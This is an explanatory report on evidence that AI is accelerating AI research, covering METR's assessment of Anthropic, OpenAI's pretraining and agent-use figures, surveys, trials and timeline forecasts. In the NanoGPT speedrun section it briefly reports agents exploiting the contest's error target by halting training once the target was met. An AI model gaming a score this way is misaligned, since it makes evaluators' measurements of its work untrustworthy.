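Researchers may also have measured the wrong thing. As *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains, existing estimates of the ratio use the efficiency of training. But the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the efficiency of finished models, and returns to research may differ between the two. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing quickly. Some improvements, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), help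 large training runs much more than small ones. Part of what looks like a return to research may therefore be a return to compute.

### The compute-bottleneck objection

The feedback condition assumes that research effort rises in step with software. Critics object that automated researchers would still have to test their ideas, and that a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments they can run. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One described a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, which more ideas would lengthen.

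The objection implies a stricter condition for acceleration even in a Cobb-Douglas function, where labour can always make up for compute. If labour rises in step with A but experiment compute stays fixed, effort rises only as A^a, where a is labour's weight, so growth accelerates only if a × λ/β exceeds 1. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give compute a weight of about two-thirds. That leaves one-third for labour, which cuts the effective return to about a third, below 1. Even Redwood Research's higher labour weight of 0.55 would reduce the return of 1.25 in *GATE* to about 0.7.

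An explosion is less likely if labour and compute are complements, because compute then limits research effort, and diminishing returns slow growth however high λ/β is. Epoch AI argued that the acceleration could last only until compute became the bottleneck, and that nobody had a good estimate of how strongly the two inputs complement each other.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that decade. If companies responded by shifting heavily from people to chips, the two must be good substitutes. This method gave a σ of about 2.6, meaning that labour easily replaces compute. Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by how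 many experiments it could support at close to the scale of the largest models. Because such experiments had become more expensive as models grew, the estimate of σ fell to about zero, meaning that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu lean towards the second result, but the data behind it are weak. They assumed that research compute was the same multiple of training compute for every company and year, because few companies publish their research compute. This comes close to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which is one of the things they needed to observe.

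The field's history is a reason to doubt that labour and raw compute are such poor substitutes. Since 2012, experiment compute has grown perhaps a hundred-million-fold and research labour perhaps a thousandfold. If ρ is −0.2 and the two inputs are in balance today, the CES formula implies that an unlimited supply of researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by only about 60%, which is hard to believe because the field was so small then. But this argument doesn't work against Whitfill and Wu's second version, because a company's supply of frontier-sized experiments has grown far less than its supply of chips.

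The disagreement therefore depends on how large experiments have to be. Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the crux is whether improvements found in small models carry over to large ones. If they do, better software reduces the compute each experiment needs and also makes researchers more productive. Labour and effective experiment compute then rise together, and the condition is again that λ/β exceeds 1, even if the two are complements. If experiments have to grow with the largest models, a company that uses its efficiency gains to train ever larger models can't run more experiments on the same budget. It could stop enlarging its models for a while, but it might then miss improvements that only work at larger scale.

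AI researchers might also need fewer experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* mentions better prediction from small trials, a shift towards methods that use less compute, and advances that need no experiments. All three are plausible, but how much they would save is unknown.

Ho and Whitfill want to replace some of this argument with experiments. A company could randomly assign research teams different compute budgets and compare what they achieve. This would measure the effect of compute directly, but only over the range of budgets the company was willing to try.

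### What Anthropic's code output implies

Research jobs have bottlenecks that faster coding doesn't remove, such as being stuck for an idea. Anthropic reported that its contributors produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) used the figure to estimate how much faster the researchers had become, but presents the estimate as a personal opinion and notes that colleagues at METR disagree.

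Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI speeds up only the coding. If research output is a Cobb-Douglas function of code and other work, eight times the code gives a speed-up of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This is above the limit of 2 in Amdahl's law because extra code can replace some of the other work. If it couldn't, and researchers wrote only useful code, the amount of code could at most have doubled, so an eightfold rise is evidence against a strict bottleneck inside the job.

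The estimate barely depends on how easily code can replace other research work. If the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) is 0.5, an eightfold rise in code output means that people code 23 times faster but spend only 17% of their time on it. They put the time they save into other research, and the total speed-up is 2.75 times. If σ is 2, they code about five times faster and spend 83% of their time on it, for a total speed-up of 2.9 times.

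Kwa's calculation is more vulnerable to doubts about how useful the code is. In a trial in early 2025, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task with AI as without it (95% confidence interval). Kwa gets a speed-up of about 1.8 to 2.1 after adjusting for this padding and for AI helping less with the most important code. Researchers may also write code of little value, or code more because they enjoy it. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, suggested that useful code might have grown only about 2.5-fold, which would give a speed-up of 1.6. Kwa's own central estimate is 2.5.

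This analysis concerns the balance between coding and other research work, so it does not settle the dispute about compute. To allow for compute, Kwa uses Redwood Research's labour weight of 0.55, which converts a 2.8-times speed-up in labour into a 1.77-times speed-up in R&D. That figure covers only the search for better methods. If this search supplies two-thirds of progress and training runs supply the rest, as Redwood Research assumes, overall progress is about 1.5 times faster.

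Kwa estimates a 2.5-fold speed-up for spring 2026, counting only AI's help with code, while Cotra estimates a tenfold speed-up for autumn, counting all of AI's help. Both could be right, but AI would have had to improve a great deal outside coding. In Kwa's Cobb-Douglas function, a tenfold speed-up could come from 20 times as much code and five times as much of everything else.

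## How fast is AI research speeding up inside the leading companies?

Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in autumn 2026 as before October 2025, according to the best outside estimate, which comes from METR's assessment of the company published on 5 November 2026. Other figures are larger, such as a fourfold gain in researchers' output or prediction error falling seven times as fast, mostly because they measure something narrower than overall progress.

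### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Most information about AI technology and its risks comes from the companies that build it, as Chan and Huamani point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though it received free use of Anthropic's models. Its work at Anthropic, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

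METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes one method of analysis. Under other reasonable choices, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which would be almost no acceleration, to 2.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that the figures for Anthropic's earlier period may be too low, in which case the company has accelerated less than it seems, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

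This kind of index also has no natural unit. "Twice as fast" means twice as many points a year, but a point near the top of the scale may represent more or less improvement than a point lower down. The benchmarks mostly contain well-specified tasks with clear answers, and METR considers the link between benchmark scores and broader ability uncertain.

### A jump, a new trend or a late arrival?

With only a few models, a single jump can look like a faster trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic's released models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after it. The unreleased models that METR saw don't fit that pattern, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump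 plus a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit the data well.

The recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. Anthropic should gain about 15 points over the next year if all of the extra progress came from a one-time jump, and closer to 29 if the trend itself has changed.

In a response to METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist raises a more serious challenge, accepting the new trend but disputing its cause. OpenAI's models also started to improve about twice as fast, but in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited AI agents with that speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic has had the same one-time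 speed-up a year later, and agents need not have caused it.

Epoch AI also dates an earlier acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models. Its fourth measure, based on a test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, and Epoch AI suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions. A change in training methods can therefore double the rate of progress on some measures without automated research.

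### How METR credits AI with the gain

Estimating AI's share of an acceleration requires subtracting the contributions of human researchers and computing power, as METR (2026) explained in a July note on measuring agents' research ability. METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, so nostalgebraist's explanation may be partly right. But it guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it calls this guess substantially uncertain.

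Suppose progress used to be one unit a year and is now two. If AI supplies 80% of the extra unit, progress without AI would be 1.2 units a year. AI then multiplies the pace by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, the same factor Lifland and colleagues arrived at. The corresponding labour speed-up is much larger.

AI probably contributes mostly through people who work with it. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". METR's finding about compute covers only training, so it doesn't rule out Tadepalli's argument that growth in experiment compute explains much of the gain.

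### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

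The missing material, which bears directly on the objections above, includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress, for example, might show whether Anthropic's methods were improving at an increasing rate or had improved once, when the company scaled up reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't examine the analysis behind that conclusion. They also can't recalculate the 80% or see how it differs between stages of training.

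Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle these questions. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

The private version of Anthropic's August report revealed more about its research speedup than the public version did. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review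 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Readers have to trust METR's judgment on all this, so its relationship with Anthropic matters. One member of the METR team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

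### OpenAI's pretraining record

Later in November, OpenAI published a measure that companies usually keep secret: the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the loss is low when it gives high probabilities to the pieces that actually follow:

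loss = average of −log(probability of the actual next piece)

OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code held out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the probability that a model typically gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2% a year before that date and 17% a year after it.

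A sevenfold change in this measure does not mean that AI progress became seven times faster. The ratio is large partly because the earlier rate was low. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, but almost entirely through post-training and reasoning. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 also had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). When Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December, he stressed that loss does not account for reinforcement learning (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

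The break in OpenAI's record may also have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human research and a stock of unused computing capacity in quick succession. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat. A backlog can speed up progress only temporarily, so this explanation would become less likely if loss kept falling at the new rate through 2027.

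The philosopher Toby Ord worries that OpenAI's measurement method produced the shape of the curve, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. General capability indexes do not show the same break. On 5 December, METR proposed that the mismatch might arise because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

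### Counting what agents do

Companies can measure how much work agents do long before that work produces a better model. OpenAI reported on 6 September 2026 that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure counts every eight hours of running time as a workday and includes agents started by other agents. Agents therefore ran for 24.8 hours per eight-hour human workday. Before June, their total running time was less than people's total working time.

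An agent-hour isn't equivalent to a human hour, because an agent may do a day's programming in that time or spend it watching a training run. OpenAI's gain could therefore be higher or lower than the equivalent of 3.1 extra researchers for each one it employs. Use is also very uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, while the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000.

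OpenAI also sorted the tokens its agents produced (the small pieces of text that models read and write) by Epoch AI's six phases of research. Every category grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and grew further, while technical help and run monitoring also grew notably. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction. Token counts are a poor measure of planning, because a decision that directs months of work may fit on one page, but the pattern matches individual models' weak results on tests of choosing research directions.

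Success rates are more informative than running time. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at researchers' tasks, and from January to July success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But over the last six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The analysis leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If open-ended research is overrepresented among those, the published rates overstate how well agents do at research as a whole.

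Some of OpenAI's best evidence comes from records that were not created to measure AI. Researchers post fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and one support team stopped holding office hours because so few people came. These changes do not show how much faster research has become, but they suggest that agents have removed a real cause of delay.

The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although OpenAI's compute supply had also grown a great deal. An interruption that month suggests that researchers still wanted to run more experiments than the available chips allowed. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed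 capacity went to other models.

### Counting code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. That share doesn't measure how fast research moves. Total code per person has grown eightfold, so the part people write, at most a fifth, could be as much as 1.6 times what each person used to write. Claude's code may mostly add to human work rather than replace it.

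Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, according to Kwa. AI tends to write longer code than people do, but Kwa doubts that this explains the recent growth, since AI already wrote most of the code when that growth began. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026, so line counts from different quarters aren't directly comparable.

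The hardest problem in measuring the speedup is that people choose different jobs when code takes less work to write. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would never have assigned someone to the job for that long, so the fixes were worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

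In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 of its researchers, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded work like the 800 fixes. Anthropic still expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

### Why self-reports mislead

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's trial in the first half of 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers thought AI made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. That slowdown no longer applies, because the tools were far weaker than today's and the developers had little practice with them. The gap of about 40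 percentage points between belief and measurement is still the best reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up.

Respondents may also be reporting how much faster they work, when what matters is how much more valuable their output is. A survey by METR (2026), published in May, distinguishes the two. For example, a researcher who used to do eight hours of core work a day might now finish it in five with AI and spend the other three on charts and tools that would have taken 24 hours by hand. The day's output would have taken 32 hours without AI, a fourfold gain in speed. But if the charts and tools are worth only as much as four hours of core work, the day's output is now worth twelve hours of core work instead of eight, a 1.5-fold gain in value.

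Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about gains in the speed and value of their work. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median reported gain was 3x for speed, but between 1.4x and 2x on three measures of value. On one of the value measures, respondents reported a gain of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and predicted 2.5x for March 2027.

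Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven people answered 10x or more on at least two measures. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. The 1.3x figure for March 2025 also falls within the months when METR measured a slowdown, although in a different group of people.

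Anthropic's earlier surveys were weaker still. Those for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each. METR (2026), reviewing the company's February risk report, found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its size, question wording and framing.

### Why the trial stopped working

METR tried to repeat its trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reported the results in February, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers from the first study (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect.

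METR considers these estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take the developer 20 hours alone.

Withholding tasks like this can hide a large gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take ten hours each without AI. AI cuts three of them to two hours each and doesn't affect the other seven, so the total falls from 100 hours to 76. If the developer withholds those three, the trial shows no effect.

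METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made the problem worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long any one task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. Higher pay might bring some developers back, but a ban on AI becomes harder to enforce as the tools get better.

### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
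|---|---|---|
| Output counts | How much work companies give to agents, with little delay | More code or running time may add little value |
| Surveys | How people think AI changes their work, including work that nobody can easily measure | People misjudge what they would have done without AI |
| Randomised trials | Whether AI caused a gain on particular tasks | They are expensive, and the people and tasks that gain most may be missing |
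| Capability trends | Whether models are improving faster | They don't identify the cause, and they appear late |

An eightfold rise in code, a fourfold gain in reported output and a doubling of progress can all be accurate, because the figures measure different things. Extra code adds less and less to research, and speeding up researchers speeds up progress by much less.

Output counts and surveys probably exaggerate AI's effect, while METR's second trial probably understates it. A capability trend measures the models people actually produced, so it doesn't require guessing what they would have done without AI. That makes METR's estimate the best single guide to Anthropic's pace, even though it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's estimate of AI's share is weaker because the evidence that would settle it is secret.

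Capability trends are also the slowest of the four to show an acceleration, because researchers first have to find an improvement, train a model with it and test the result. Part of the work behind the doubling METR reported in November was therefore months old by then, and the effect of the agents Anthropic was using in November will show up only in later models.

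## How can full automation be studied before it arrives?

Because capability trends lag behind the research that drives them, researchers have tried to study full automation in advance. They give agents a small research problem and measure how much progress they make for the money spent, project current trends to a date, and run tabletop exercises in which officials and executives act out the crisis.

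### How far does money take an agent?

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants use the same eight chips and must reach the same prediction error, but can change anything else about the training recipe. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 records.

In July 2026, METR used the contest to introduce a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones.

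To find it, METR first had to put a price on human progress. Two prolific contestants estimated that six of their records had taken about 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record, and corrected for its habit of guessing low. The result was about 16 hours of work for each 1% of improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. That price hardly changed while training times halved, so the human curve is close to a straight line:

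human improvement (%) = spending / $2,500

METR then had six AI models try to improve on a record from March 2026, spending up to $10,000 per run on model use and chips. Training times vary randomly, so METR reran the claimed improvements at least 40 times. All the apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300, with Claude Opus 4.8 the highest and GPT-5.5 at $2,300.

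The gains did flatten. The newer models kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, but each doubling of the budget added about the same gain, whereas doubling a person's budget doubles the gain. Opus 4.8 ended with an improvement of about 1.5% for $10,000, which at METR's price would have bought about 4% from people. METR compares this to picking apples, where a picker who can reach only the low branches gets very little from a second trip up the tree.

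A concrete sign of full automation, then, might be that agents' returns stop shrinking faster than people's. The two curves would never cross, so there would be no horizon. METR notes that if this held across frontier AI R&D, the work would count as automated by many definitions.

The dollar figures depend heavily on a rough estimate of what 1% of improvement costs in human work. If it costs $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon drops to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400, so a tenfold change in the estimate changes the horizon more than a hundredfold. Comparisons between models are less sensitive to this estimate, although GPT-5.5 comes out slightly ahead at the lowest estimate.

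The quality of the work was also mixed. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two best models' ideas, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. Some changes exploited the contest's error target, for example by stopping training as soon as the error reached it. In trial runs that started from a 2024 record, one agent applied improvements it remembered from the contest's later history, so METR moved to a more recent starting point.

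### Do small experiments predict large ones?

Some of what works on NanoGPT carries over. For the speedrun, contestants invented Muon, a rule for adjusting a model during training, and developers have since adopted it widely. METR (2026) argued in April that public contests are most informative when the task resembles real AI R&D, and training a language model does.

But METR also needed a problem with one clear score, cheap checks and a history of steady progress, and agents do best on such problems. Developers may not learn whether a change to a frontier model's pretraining works until they have spent millions of dollars on computing. At that price, an agent can't try 650 variants, as GPT-5.5 did on NanoGPT, so the study probably overstates how well agents can do AI research.

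Testing agents alone also leaves out the people who use them. METR concluded in July that agents working alone had made almost no difference to progress on NanoGPT. This is compatible with its later report on Anthropic, where AI contributed mainly through the researchers working with it. METR would like to measure what researchers and agents achieve together but says the experiment is hard to organise.

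The change between generations of models is more useful than any single horizon. Models from summer 2025 found nothing, and models from 2026 found as much as one or two human contributions. However, one contest and one long run per model are weak evidence of a trend, and companies have already replaced the models that METR tested.

### What forecasters expect

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on the effects of faster AI research. They recruited eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. The main question was how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

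METR then asked both groups what they would forecast if AI had outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, which removed most of the disagreement, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their estimates. Success on day-long tasks would have changed neither group's forecasts much, since many forecasters already expected it.

The two groups disagreed far more about the effects on society. METR asked about four extreme events, covering global energy use halving or doubling within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when told to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. Experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AI could do almost anything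 people can. Superforecasters were split on that, and many expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit the effects.

Only eighteen people answered the survey, too few to settle anything, and their answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. METR calls the results suggestive. The survey also offers little guidance on jobs, benefits or public budgets, because the extreme events it covered were about energy and disasters.

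The experts' predictions about the pace of AI have been more accurate so far. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These predictions were about what AI can do, so a forecaster who got them wrong could still be right that power stations take years to build.

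### Why the timeline models disagree

Other forecasters build models that estimate a date from assumptions about computing power, better methods and automation. The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters and treats coding and research taste separately. It first predicts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. It then projects improvements in research taste until there is a superhuman AI researcher, at which point the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best researchers without AI.

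The model originally dated the automated coder from METR's time horizons. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two alternatives, company revenue and the speed-up that AI gives programmers, because nobody knows which time horizon would be long enough. The speed-up method has a simple version:

months to automated coder = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Here u is today's coding speed-up, U is the speed-up an automated coder would give, and d is the number of months in which the gain above 1 doubles. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put u at 2, U at 20 and d at 5. These values give about 21 months, or May 2028. If programmers were already four times faster, as Anthropic's staff had reported in April, the date would be about eight months earlier. A doubling time of 3.5 months would make it about six months earlier.

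In February 2026, METR (2026) had published a much simpler model with eight parameters. It follows the share of AI R&D tasks that AI can do, which rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows:

share automated = 1 / (1 + (E₅₀ / E)^v)

E is effective compute, E₅₀ is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute. METR allowed 1/v to range from 1.5 to 4.2. If 1/v is 1.5, going from 50% to 99% of tasks requires about 1,000 times as much effective compute, which would take under three years at the growth rate METR assumed for January 2026, roughly 13-fold a year. If 1/v is 4.2, it requires about 240 million times as much, which would take seven and a half years at the same rate.

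METR's median date for 99% automation was 2032. METR deliberately made its model conservative: automation never quite reaches 100%, faster work on some tasks can't make up for slow work on others, and research taste isn't a separate skill that could speed up progress further. The model is less conservative about computing power, because it lets extra labour make up for any shortage of compute, while the AI Futures Project's model does not. METR found that the results depended most on v and on how quickly better methods get harder to find. The AI Futures Project's original model was extremely sensitive to whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, an assumption that alone could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

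| Forecast | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 time-horizon model, 2025 | Superhuman coder | January 2027 |
| AI Futures Project's model, December 2025 | Superhuman coder | December 2031 |
| METR's model, February 2026 | 99% of AI R&D automated | 2032 |
| AI Futures Project's three forecasters, August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 to January 2030 |
| AI Futures Project's model fitted to METR's findings, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | February 2027 |

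The milestones differ, which makes the last row more striking, because a superhuman researcher is harder to build than an automated coder.

### How the forecasts have fared

The first two rows of the table come from overlapping groups of forecasters, less than a year apart. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes about two years of the nearly five-year delay to giving early automation less effect. The older model left out the increasing difficulty of finding better methods, and a bug inflated the speed-up from AI on the way to the milestone. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff, the need for experiment compute, and new estimates for other parameters each added about a year.

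The forecast dates then moved earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one quarter, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that by August it was November 2027. Eli Lifland's median was January 2030, with a one-in-ten chance of a date after October 2070.

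METR's report on Anthropic led to the largest revision. It implied that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of the model had predicted less than a 4% chance of that speedup for November 2026. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development.

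February 2027 deserves less weight than the later dates. When an observation falls in the top 4% of a model's predictions, the model may be wrong, and the few simulations that match the observation have the most extreme assumptions. Lifland and colleagues looked for a fault in the model but reached no firm conclusion. The fit also does not account for the large uncertainty in METR's estimate. Adding a second data point, a speed-up of 1.2 in May, pushed the date later.

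Grades for *AI 2027*, the project's scenario of a rapid rise to superintelligence, have been just as unstable. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The speed-up of research lagged further behind than most other measures, but in November it came out five months ahead. Forecasters outside the project have also shifted their views. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argued that full automation before 2028 would probably need a breakthrough that departed from the existing trend.

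Many of the newer forecasts share one source, METR's report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to it from the AI Futures Project, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and others, along with many sceptics. People who shorten their timelines because of the same report don't confirm one another, since they are all wrong if METR's estimate is too high.

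Forecasters sometimes can't agree that a milestone has passed. OpenAI announced its automated research intern in September, but a month later FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting service, put a 43% chance on the announcement meeting the target's strict definition. FutureSearch also put a 31% chance on Google DeepMind reporting by the end of 2027 that it had crossed its own thresholds for automated AI research. Forecasters can resolve that question by checking a published document.

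### What a fire drill would test

Most of these dates assume that AI develops as fast as technology allows. A tabletop exercise can explore whether people would slow it and how quickly they could agree to do so. Participants take roles, receive news of an unfolding crisis and decide how to respond. In May 2026, Anthropic asked how to run such a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion to test company leaders, boards and governments. It left open whether companies or governments should have the power to slow an acceleration, and whether they would need something like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Jack Clark, who heads the company's institute, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that he saw a better than 60% chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028.

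The drill would start with who learns what. A few researchers would probably see the first odd results and might reasonably attribute them to a good month. Someone would have to decide when to tell the chief executive, the board and the government, and how much of the data to show each of them.

The next difficulty is determining who has the authority to order a pause. A chief executive can stop a company's training run and the board can dismiss the chief executive, but neither can stop a rival's run. A minister may want a pause but have no legal power to order one. A drill would make the players name the person who can give the order and find the document that grants that authority.

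The organisers would also keep track of time. If AI is progressing at three times its old pace, the three months between quarterly board meetings bring as much progress as nine months used to. A board that waits until its next meeting for a fuller analysis is therefore making a large decision, perhaps without noticing.

### Exercises people have held

The American research organisation RAND has run the largest series. Participants play the senior officials who advise the president on national security, in a meeting about a sudden AI crisis. By October 2025 RAND had held 52 two-hour sessions on nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player-hours, according to Girven, which works out at about 13 players a session.

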